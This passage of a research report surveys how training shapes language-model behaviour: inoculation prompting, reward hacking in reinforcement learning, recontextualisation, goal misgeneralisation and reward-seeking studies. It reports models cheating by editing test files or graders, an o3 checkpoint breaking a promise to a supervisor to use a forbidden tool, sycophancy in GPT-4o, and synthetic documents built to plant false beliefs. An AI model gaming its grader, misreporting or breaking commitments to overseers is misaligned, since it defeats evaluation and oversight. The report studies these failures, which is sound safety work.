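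A developer can screen prompts before training by checking how strongly each one brings out the unwanted trait. Prompts that brought it out more strongly tended to give more protection, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases. The exception was a base model that did not follow the request to cheat, though Wichers and colleagues found that some of the prompts protected it anyway. Small changes in wording can also matter. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced flattery far more than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

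The method requires a developer to know in advance what might go wrong. In some cases it became less effective with longer training, and two of the six models tested became more likely to misbehave when asked to.

### Cheating during reinforcement learning

Both teams used SFT on fixed answers. Reinforcement learning raises a further problem, because the policy can discover forms of reward hacking that nobody demonstrated, earning a reward through a flaw in the grading without doing the intended task.

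In *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, but it can also cheat by editing the file that checks the answer. When trained directly with reinforcement learning, only two of eight models learned to cheat. The researchers then fine-tuned models on about 15,600 attempts by OpenAI's o4-mini that had passed the check, 1.2% of which were cheats. After this, Qwen2.5-7B began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning and ended up cheating on 96% of problems. Llama 3.1 8B still did not cheat. The models that cheated also did so on other programming tests. As with the goblins, a few reused answers were enough to start a habit that later rewards could strengthen.

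In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found that models which learned to hack rewards in a realistic reinforcement-learning set-up became misaligned more generally, beyond programming. Ordinary safety training on chat-like prompts then removed the misalignment in chats, but up to 70% of it remained when the models worked as agents. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues report in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) that inoculation prompting reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in the Anthropic study, and that Anthropic has started using it to train Claude.

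The Anthropic researchers' explanation is that cheating goes along with other bad conduct in pretraining text, so a model rewarded for cheating may move towards bad conduct in general. If the prompt says that hacking is allowed, the same action is compatible with being a good assistant. On this account, the prompt can prevent the broader shift even if the model continues to hack.

The timing of the inoculation prompt also mattered. In the successful Anthropic runs, the model wrote its answers with the prompt present and then trained on them with the same prompt. When the researchers instead added the prompt to existing answers and trained the model on them with SFT, the misalignment still spread, especially to agentic tasks.

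*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) independently reproduced the main result with an open-source set-up and four or five runs per condition. Reward hacking increased misalignment, while inoculation prompting and removing the flaws from the tasks both reduced it. The paper also tested whether training on synthetic documents could give the same protection. In behavioural tests, the models seemed to have absorbed the documents' message, but reward hacking still made them misaligned. Documents steered later learning when they taught a new association instead of overriding an old one.

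### Recontextualisation

In reinforcement learning, unlike in SFT, the model writes its training answers in response to the inoculation prompt's request for bad behaviour, so it produces more of that behaviour for a flawed reward to reinforce. Recontextualisation avoids this by having the model answer under an instruction that discourages the bad behaviour. The program then replaces that instruction with a more permissive one and updates the weights as if the model had answered the permissive one.

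| Method | Prompt when writing answers | Prompt when updating weights |
|---|---|---|
| Context distillation | desired instruction | no instruction |
| Inoculation with SFT | any, since the answers already exist | asks for the bad behaviour |
| Inoculation with reinforcement learning | asks for or permits the bad behaviour | the same |
| Recontextualisation | discourages the bad behaviour | permits or asks for it |

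Developers might, for instance, generate answers with the prompt "be honest to the user", then train the model on those answers with a prompt that tells it to lie. The honest answers teach the model to stay honest even when told to lie. Any lies among the answers are consistent with the training prompt, so they are less likely to teach the model to lie unprompted.

*Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* (ICML 2026) reports that the method kept models from tailoring chat answers to known grading criteria at the expense of quality, writing special cases to pass incorrect tests, overwriting the function that graded their code, and becoming sycophantic. The reward stayed flawed in all four settings. In the sycophancy experiment, for example, it was the answer's quality plus a quarter of its sycophancy score.

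If a model generates answers under a prompt that encourages cheating, and is then trained on those answers without the encouragement, it learns to cheat more, even if all the answers are correct.

The method can weaken instruction following. In another experiment, a model lied in only about 25% of its answers at the start, but all of its recontextualised prompts told it to lie, so it may have learned to ignore instructions. In the sycophancy experiment, instruction following was about two percentage points weaker on one test. Methods such as GRPO also assume that answers come from the policy's distribution under the training prompt, which is no longer true with recontextualised prompts. This mismatch happened to restrain the training in a helpful way, but it could slow learning on harder tasks.

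Recontextualisation is also less useful when the reward is good. With a lie detector that caught 70% of lies, it produced more honest models than ordinary training, but with one that caught 95%, ordinary training produced more honest ones. A developer often doesn't know which case applies.

### Is it the request or just the fixed prompt?

The main objection to the evidence for inoculation is that any fixed text in the training prompt might have some of the same effect. If every training example begins with the same sentence, the model can learn to show the trait only when that sentence is present. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* calls this conditionalisation. A test without the sentence would then show less of the trait, even if the sentence were unrelated to the trait.

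In the toy model, a wanted trait, such as capital letters, and an unwanted one, such as Spanish, both start at a = −4 and have to reach a + b = 4 under the training prompt. If that prompt is an irrelevant sentence, b starts at 0 for both traits, so half of the learning goes into b and both traits end up at 50% without the sentence. If the prompt asks for Spanish, b starts at 6 for Spanish but 0 for capitals. Without the request, Spanish then falls well below 50%, but capitals still fall only to 50%.

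As a test, the paper replaces the single inoculation prompt with thousands of rewordings. Each wording appears too rarely for the model to associate much with it, so nearly all the learning goes into a.

| Training prompt in the toy model | Capitals without the prompt | Spanish without the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| none | 98% | 98% |
| one irrelevant sentence | 50% | 50% |
| one request for Spanish | 50% | 5% |
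| thousands of rewordings of the request | 98% | 12% |

The actual results only partly follow this pattern. Across seven set-ups from the two original papers, irrelevant training prompts, such as a statement that Venus spins clockwise, often suppressed traits, sometimes as much as a real inoculation prompt did. But when the traits were Spanish and capitals, irrelevant prompts made both spread more. A fixed inoculation prompt usually weakened the wanted trait along with the unwanted one.

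Rewording the prompt usually brought the wanted trait back. In some experiments the unwanted trait stayed low, as it should with real inoculation, but in most others it returned too. Rewording removed all of the protection against emergent misalignment with insecure code, and most of it with examples of reward hacking.

So conditionalisation explains part of the effect, and how much it explains varies greatly between set-ups. It can't easily explain all of it. Wichers and colleagues found irrelevant instructions such as "Do not write any code in C#" much less effective than requests to cheat, and the near-copy of Tan and colleagues' prompt also failed. The paper itself concludes that inoculation, when it works well, mainly acts on the unwanted trait.

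The rewording test does not cleanly separate inoculation from conditionalisation either. A relevant prompt may help because the model quickly learns to tie the unwanted trait to it, even if the prompt did not bring out the trait before training. That could explain the protection Wichers and colleagues saw in their base model. Using thousands of wordings might slow this learning, and some real inoculation would then look like conditionalisation in the test. Most of the experiments also used small models and one training run per condition.

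A prompt can also cause problems if it asks for exactly what the data contain, such as harmful medical advice. With that prompt, the model may already give answers like those in the data before training. In that case it learns little, and both the wanted and unwanted traits stay weak.

### When behaviour spreads and when it stays tied

A trait tied to a training prompt can return when that prompt is used again. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, trained small Qwen models on harmful advice with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt. The 7-billion-parameter models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time without a system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the training prompt.

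Other prompts can bring a trait back too, and they are hard to predict. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on data that included 90 answers matching Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format. Asked for its name in that format, the model answered "Hitler" 31% of the time. When they trained with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", the model almost never gave that answer without a system prompt, but nearly always did with the training prompt. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often brought out the Hitler persona. Results varied widely between runs, and far fewer prompts triggered the persona after training with a different inoculation prompt.

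Kwon and colleagues found that wording does not reliably predict which prompts act as these triggers. A better predictor is how closely the model's internal state just before it answers resembles its state during the inoculated training. Across prompts, this similarity had a rank correlation of 0.89 with misalignment in the 7-billion-parameter models, compared with 0.67 for text similarity. For models trained to write in capitals, the figures were 0.90 and −0.24. These results are only correlational, because the researchers did not alter the internal states to see whether the behaviour changed.

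Including examples of good behaviour under other prompts also ties bad behaviour to the context in which it was trained. In the toy model, the good examples push a down while the bad examples keep a + b high. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% harmless chats. The resulting model gave misaligned answers to under 0.4% of ordinary questions, but to 25% when a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string. A developer who tested only ordinary questions would have thought the model was safe.

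Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, use this effect on purpose. They take the 5% of examples that show the wanted trait without the unwanted one, pair them with varied prompts that do not ask for the unwanted trait, and repeat them until they make up a quarter of the training. All other examples keep the inoculation prompt. In all six of their set-ups, the unwanted trait appeared less under unrelated prompts than with ordinary inoculation, and on average the models kept more of the wanted trait. But if examples that show the unwanted trait are mistakenly included in the repeated group, the model again learns that trait under ordinary prompts.

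Users can still bring out an inoculated trait by asking for it. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) argues that inoculation hides a trait behind a label rather than deleting it, and it uses a trained label that users cannot type. An untypeable label without that training was not enough to keep the trait hidden. In one Qwen model, a system prompt containing only the letter "z" brought it back.

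Training on the model's own answers reduces these hidden triggers, though not reliably. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions wrongly, using a prompt that asked for wrong answers. When later given that prompt, the model gave misaligned answers to 11.6% of unrelated questions if it had been trained on its own answers, and 21.6% if it had been trained on another model's. Adding written reasoning to the training data also lowered the rate, from 18.4% to 3.1% for DeepSeek-V3.1, perhaps because the reasoning explains that the user wants a wrong answer. These effects may partly explain why inoculation worked well in Anthropic's reinforcement learning, where the models wrote and reasoned through their own answers.

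None of this yet lets a developer predict how far a particular habit will spread. The model learned to mention goblins under a fixed prompt, but the habit spread beyond that prompt anyway. The Nerdy prompt asked for playfulness, so the model still had to learn to mention goblins. OpenAI's account describes nothing in training that discouraged the habit elsewhere until the company filtered its data, and the reused answers may have taught the habit without the prompt.

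## Why the weights, and not a description, determine behaviour

A model's behaviour depends on its weights and the text it receives, so a description of desired behaviour has an effect only if it changes the weights or appears in that text. ChatGPT's habit of talking about goblins, for example, came from rewards, though nobody at OpenAI had asked for it, and it stayed in the weights after the company retired the Nerdy prompt.

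### From an intention to an answer

The probability of each answer depends on the weights θ, the prompt c and the request x. It does not depend directly on the developer's intention, the reward or a published specification. A specification affects the model's behaviour only if it is part of c or influences θ during training.

During reinforcement learning, the reward only scales the updates to the weights. Two developers might start from the same weights and use the same prompts and random draws, but one wants a truthful model and the other wants a model that impresses labellers. If their graders agree on every score, every update is the same and both developers end up with identical weights. A developer's aim can affect the model only through the scores, the prompts or the choice of training data.

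The scores also don't fully determine which rule a model learns. Suppose every training request comes from Europe and the grader rewards metric units. A model could learn to use metric units everywhere, or to use whatever units are normal in the user's country. Both rules produce the same answers in training, so they get the same scores. They produce different answers when an American asks for an oven temperature. What the model does then depends on its starting weights and on which rule was easier to learn. If the developer wrote "metric for everyone" in a memo, that can affect the answer only if the memo influenced the training or is in the prompt.

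### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this kind of failure in CoinRun, a video game in which a character dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The researchers trained an agent with PPO. The reward was correct throughout, since the agent received 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged enemies competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

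An agent that runs right will often hit the coin by accident, so its success rate can be misleading. A similar agent in *CoinRun* (2023) got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The paper suggests the difference may come merely from avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues also looked at the two parts of the agent that PPO trains, the policy and the value model. The value model's predictions were highest near the end wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. So although both parts were trained on the same reward, the value model had learned to assign high value to the wall, while the policy had learned to move right.

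In another experiment, the agent earned its reward by reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When the researchers then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Here the reward does not even establish which choice is correct, because "reach the line" and "reach the yellow object" had meant the same thing in every training maze.

The agent pursued the coin far more reliably when just 2% of the training levels had it in a random place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that placing coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them elsewhere too. Varied placement helps because an agent that chases the coin then earns more reward than one that only runs right.

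These agents began with random weights and could not read, whereas a language model already has a concept of a coin and can follow an instruction to collect one. The experiments show that a correct reward can produce the wrong goal, but because of this difference they do not show how often this happens in assistants. The shipping experiment by Baines and colleagues is a closer parallel, since its ambiguous examples fitted both a written charter and the pursuit of profit.

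### Does training on reward make reward the goal?

An agent trained to collect coins may learn to pursue something else, such as reward itself. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued against expecting agents to pursue reward. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it would reliably choose getting reward without completing its task over completing the task without reward. Turner sees reward as a signal that changes the agent, and considers "cognition-updater" a less misleading name for it.

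Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, such as recognising rubbish and grasping it. If the robot later works out what the button does, its decisions will still be about rubbish, because no press has reinforced a plan to get the button pressed. It may avoid the button, because pressing it would make the robot more likely to press buttons and less likely to tidy up.

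Turner answers the objection that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward by arguing that it selects equally for agents that seek anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in every training level, agents that seek red objects do as well as agents that seek reward. Similarly, evolution selected for passing on genes but produced people who care about other things.

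Another objection relies on convergence theorems, which prove that some algorithms eventually find the policy with the highest reward. Value iteration, for example, keeps an estimate V of the future reward from each state s and repeatedly updates it:

$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a \big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma V(s') \,\big],$$

where s′ is the state that follows action a, and γ makes later rewards count for less. Suppose γ is 0.9 and a press of the button is worth 100. Eight steps away from the button, the press is still worth 100 × 0.9⁸ ≈ 43. Binning one piece of rubbish at every step forever, at a reward of 1 each, is worth only 10. The algorithm therefore sends the robot to the button, even if the robot has never pressed it.

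PPO offers no such guarantee in practice, because an update directly reinforces pressing the button only if a rollout includes that action. Turner points out that an agent in the real world could not try every action anyway, since some would destroy it.

### Replies to Turner

A note added in 2023 limits the essay to methods such as PPO and REINFORCE, which adjust a policy without planning ahead. The online discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target* gives examples of systems that do search for reward, including best-of-n sampling and AlphaZero, a chess and Go program that looks ahead for moves likely to win. In best-of-n sampling, the reward model helps to choose the answer, so behaviour depends on its weights φ as well as on θ. But φ is still a set of weights, and it may differ from what the developer had in mind.

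A longer reply in the same discussion argues that even PPO or REINFORCE can train a network that pursues reward. Suppose a network chooses between two slot-machine arms, and only the left one pays. If the network has no input, it learns to pull left and keeps doing so even if the arms are swapped after training. If it receives its own history of rewards, it can learn to switch arms after several failures, and can still switch once its weights are frozen.

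For example, if the good arm pays half the time and the bad arm never does, each failure doubles the odds that a swap has happened. Starting from odds of 1 to 20, five failures raise them to 32 to 20, and it makes sense to switch. The network can do this only because its input includes the reward, so the example is consistent with behaviour depending only on weights and input. But it also shows that a policy gradient can produce a policy that pursues reward. A coding agent that reads its test results before trying again similarly receives feedback as input.

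Other critics thought that few researchers had held the view Turner attacked. Langosco and colleagues had already argued that training on a reward does not guarantee that an agent will pursue it. Turner quoted textbook definitions in which the agent's job is to maximise reward, though these could also describe the training algorithm. *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* proposes the narrower claim that a policy trained with current methods does not necessarily act to maximise reward. This is hard to dispute, but it does not establish how often such policies arise.

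Critics also argued that when the reward and the task differ during training, selection favours an agent that tracks the reward, since it receives more reward than one that does the task. Turner's example of the red object does not address this argument, because the goal and the reward always coincide in that example, unlike with a flawed grader.

In a later essay on the website TurnTrout, Turner withdrew part of the 2022 argument. Turner had assumed that an agent knows nothing about reward early in training, so thoughts about reward could not be reinforced until other goals had formed. But language models have already read about reward before reinforcement learning begins. They have also read that clever AI systems pursue reward, and may come to act that way. Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not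 produce it spontaneously.

Turner's main evidence is an Anthropic experiment in which Claude modified its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials. Most of the cheating developers see is what Turner calls specification gaming, such as hard-coding a test's expected outputs. To refute the prediction, a model would have to choose reward over completing the task more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks, and try to influence the reward signal itself. It would also have to learn this without instructions or demonstrations.

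*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) comes closer to these conditions. It trained models in four environments with loopholes, one of which exposed a score field the model could manipulate. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to. In several cases, this behaviour was also more persistent after reinforcement learning than after SFT on another model's exploits. But task performance sometimes stayed the same or improved, so the exploits alone do not show that the models preferred reward to the task.

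### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for a broader tendency, reward-seeking. The study was a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader may be a reward model, an automatic test or a monitor.

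Reward-seeking is hard to see in ordinary use, because a model that serves its users and a model that serves its grader behave alike whenever both want the same thing. The researchers therefore gave models false beliefs about what each of them wants. Their method is called contrastive synthetic document fine-tuning:

1. A language model writes about 4,600 documents, such as news articles and training manuals, set in a world where OpenAI's code grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python. It writes as many again about users who prefer ordinary loops.
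2. The researchers fine-tune one copy of the model under test on both sets, about 20 million tokens in all.
3. They fine-tune a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. Both copies solve the same programming tasks, and the researchers count how often each uses comprehensions.

The documents describe only what the grader and the users prefer, never how AI models behave, so that the model has no behaviour to imitate. The measure that results, called the grader gap, compares how often the two copies show a feature f, such as comprehensions:

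$$\text{grader gap} = p(f \mid \text{grader prefers } f) - p(f \mid \text{grader prefers the alternative}).$$

Here p is the share of answers with the feature. In both copies, the documents say that the opposing party, here the users, prefers the opposite of what the grader prefers. If the first copy uses comprehensions in 70% of its answers and the second in 30%, the gap is 40 points in the grader's favour. A model that ignores both parties has a gap of zero, and one that sides with the users has a negative gap. To average over several tests, the researchers use the difference in log-odds, because a share that is already near 0% or 100% cannot move much further.

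The opposing party is necessary because a model can infer one party's preference from another's. In an early experiment without an opposing party, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership was given documents in which EU law favoured comprehensions. It reasoned that the leadership would endorse EU law, and started using comprehensions.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, each to please one party (the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership). On short Python tasks, the measured gaps matched the party each version was trained to please. On three other tests, the user-pleasing version leaned slightly towards the grader, perhaps because the original model already leaned that way and the version had learned its new persona only weakly.

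### Results from o3 and from models that cheat

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved copies, from a training run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training, so the results do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the later checkpoints sided more strongly with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. The gaps between these other parties changed comparatively little, so the models had not just become more responsive to documents in general. Results on individual tests were less uniform. Of the four tests also used to check the method, two showed a clear rise in siding with the grader and two gave mixed results.

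The same method can test honesty. In one task, a model needs a file-editing tool to finish its work, but to get the access it needs, it must promise a supervisor never to use that tool. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders at OpenAI who demand honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke its promise.

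| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gap grew from about 0.75 to 4.2 in log-odds. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed the same pattern.

Before this fine-tuning, the late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate. The documents about leaders who demand honesty therefore barely changed its behaviour, whereas those about a grader that rewards honesty changed it enormously. In a transcript that the researchers chose as an illustration, the model recalled the claim that OpenAI's leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader would run the tests, promised not to use the tool, and used it anyway because it thought the grader would reward that.

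Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained by reinforcement learning on coding tasks. Both had learned to cheat by editing the test files. After this training, the average grader gap in the use of comprehensions had risen from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Redwood had independently judged that the training had less effect on the Kimi model.

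The documents never mentioned editing test files, so the larger gaps suggest that these models had learned a general tendency to satisfy the grader, not just one trick.

### Beliefs in the prompt and beliefs in the weights

Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have taken much less work, but the researchers had two reasons not to rely on this. The beliefs were false and often implausible (one was that OpenAI's leaders had made a rule in favour of for-loops), so a model might reject them. A conflict between a grader and a user also looks like a test, and a model that recognises the test may give whichever answer it predicts the evaluator wants.

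The early and late o3 checkpoints were also tested with the preferences stated in the prompt, along with a hint to consider each party's preferences. Every gap that involved the grader was in its favour, so a prompt can reveal reward-seeking. But the gaps did not rise consistently over the training run. With the preferences in the user's message, the gap between the grader and users rose from 56 to 69 points, while the gap between the grader and OpenAI's leadership fell from 50 to 48. With the preferences in the system prompt, the early checkpoint had the larger gaps. GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, shifted clearly towards the grader when the preferences were in the developer's part of the prompt. When they were in the user's message, it shifted by only 17 points against users and 5 against the leadership.

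The effect of a statement about the grader therefore depended on whether it was in the weights or the prompt, and on its position within the prompt. This does not prove that the documents give the more accurate measurement. The researchers distrust the prompted results partly because prompting did not show the rise they expected, while the documents did. The late checkpoint also followed instructions less reliably in general, which could shrink its prompted gaps without any change in reward-seeking. The comparison with Redwood's models is better evidence for the document method, because those models were known to have been trained on a flawed reward.

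### What reward-seeking says about wanting reward

The study measures how much behaviour depends on beliefs about the grader, and several motives could produce this dependence. A model might value approval for its own sake, or seek it to protect some other goal, for instance by avoiding further training. The study counts both as reward-seeking and does not separate them. A model might also treat the grader's standard as the definition of doing the task properly, which sounds less sinister but would lead to the same broken promises.

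None of the results shows a model that meets Turner's definition of a reward optimiser. Breaking the promise allows the model to finish its task, so it never has to choose between the task and the reward in that test. The choice between comprehensions and loops does not affect whether a program works. The grader gap does not measure attempts to tamper with the reward signal.

Reinforcement learning apparently strengthened a general disposition in the late o3 checkpoint to act on new information about what a grader wants. The checkpoint learned about the grader's supposed preferences only after this training, so no reward had reinforced those particular preferences, but it still acted on them. These results count against the more reassuring idea that reward leaves behind only the habits it has reinforced.

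The evidence for a rise comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. Fine-tuning on 20 million tokens might also have changed the models in ways the researchers did not look for. But if the finding holds more widely, ordinary honesty tests have a serious weakness. A model that keeps its promises because it expects honesty to score well will pass them, but may behave differently when it expects other behaviour to score well.

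### GPT-4o's sycophancy

In April 2025, the rewards OpenAI used for GPT-4o led to behaviour that conflicted with the company's stated aims. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* describes a default personality meant to be useful, supportive and respectful of different values, and lists honesty among the principles of the Model Spec. According to the same document, the company taught its models to apply such principles partly through users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. However, a thumbs-up shows that a user liked an answer, whether or not it was honest.

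OpenAI's 25 April update added these ratings as a further reward signal. In a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the company said that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that the changes had "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had kept sycophancy in check.

A small invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a frank answer scores 1.0 on the primary signal and 0.2 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. The total reward is the primary score plus w times the rating:

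| Weight on ratings, w | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 0.3 | 1.06 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.50 |

Flattery scores higher once w exceeds about 0.57, even if nobody decides that flattery is desirable or changes the written principles. OpenAI acknowledged that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, thought that using thumbs-up data at all was risky.

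The new system prompt reduced the harm before OpenAI restored the earlier weights, so an instruction can counteract a trained tendency, at least partly. OpenAI's plans to prevent a recurrence included changing both training and system prompts.

The episode was not a controlled experiment, because the update also included other changes, and the public evidence that the ratings were responsible is OpenAI's own account. Still, OpenAI had honesty among its written principles and nevertheless trained and released a model that flattered people.

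### How much a description can do

A model's behaviour depends on both its weights and the text it is given, so the claim that weights and not descriptions determine behaviour is too strong if taken literally. If one model behaves differently in two conversations, the difference must come from the text or from random sampling, because the weights haven't changed. Someone who uses a single assistant all day will therefore mostly notice the influence of prompts. Any difference beyond chance between two models given the same prompt and settings must come from their weights.

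The weights have priority in a narrower sense, because they determine what effect each piece of text has. In the invented example from the start of the report, the instruction "Use metric units" raised the share of metric answers from 20% to 95%. A model trained to ignore instructions in that position would stay at 20%, and one rewarded for doing the opposite of what was instructed might fall to 2%. If the developer added a sentence insisting that the model obey the instruction, the same weights would determine the effect of that sentence too.

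The same limit applies to descriptions used as training data. Training on Anthropic's documents about well-behaved AI systems made a model much less likely to resort to blackmail, but a model in the shipping experiment sometimes quoted its charter and then broke it. Both models had learned from text about good conduct, and a developer could not have told from that text which model would act on it. The developer has to test the trained model, especially in cases where following the description and getting a high score from the grader require different answers.
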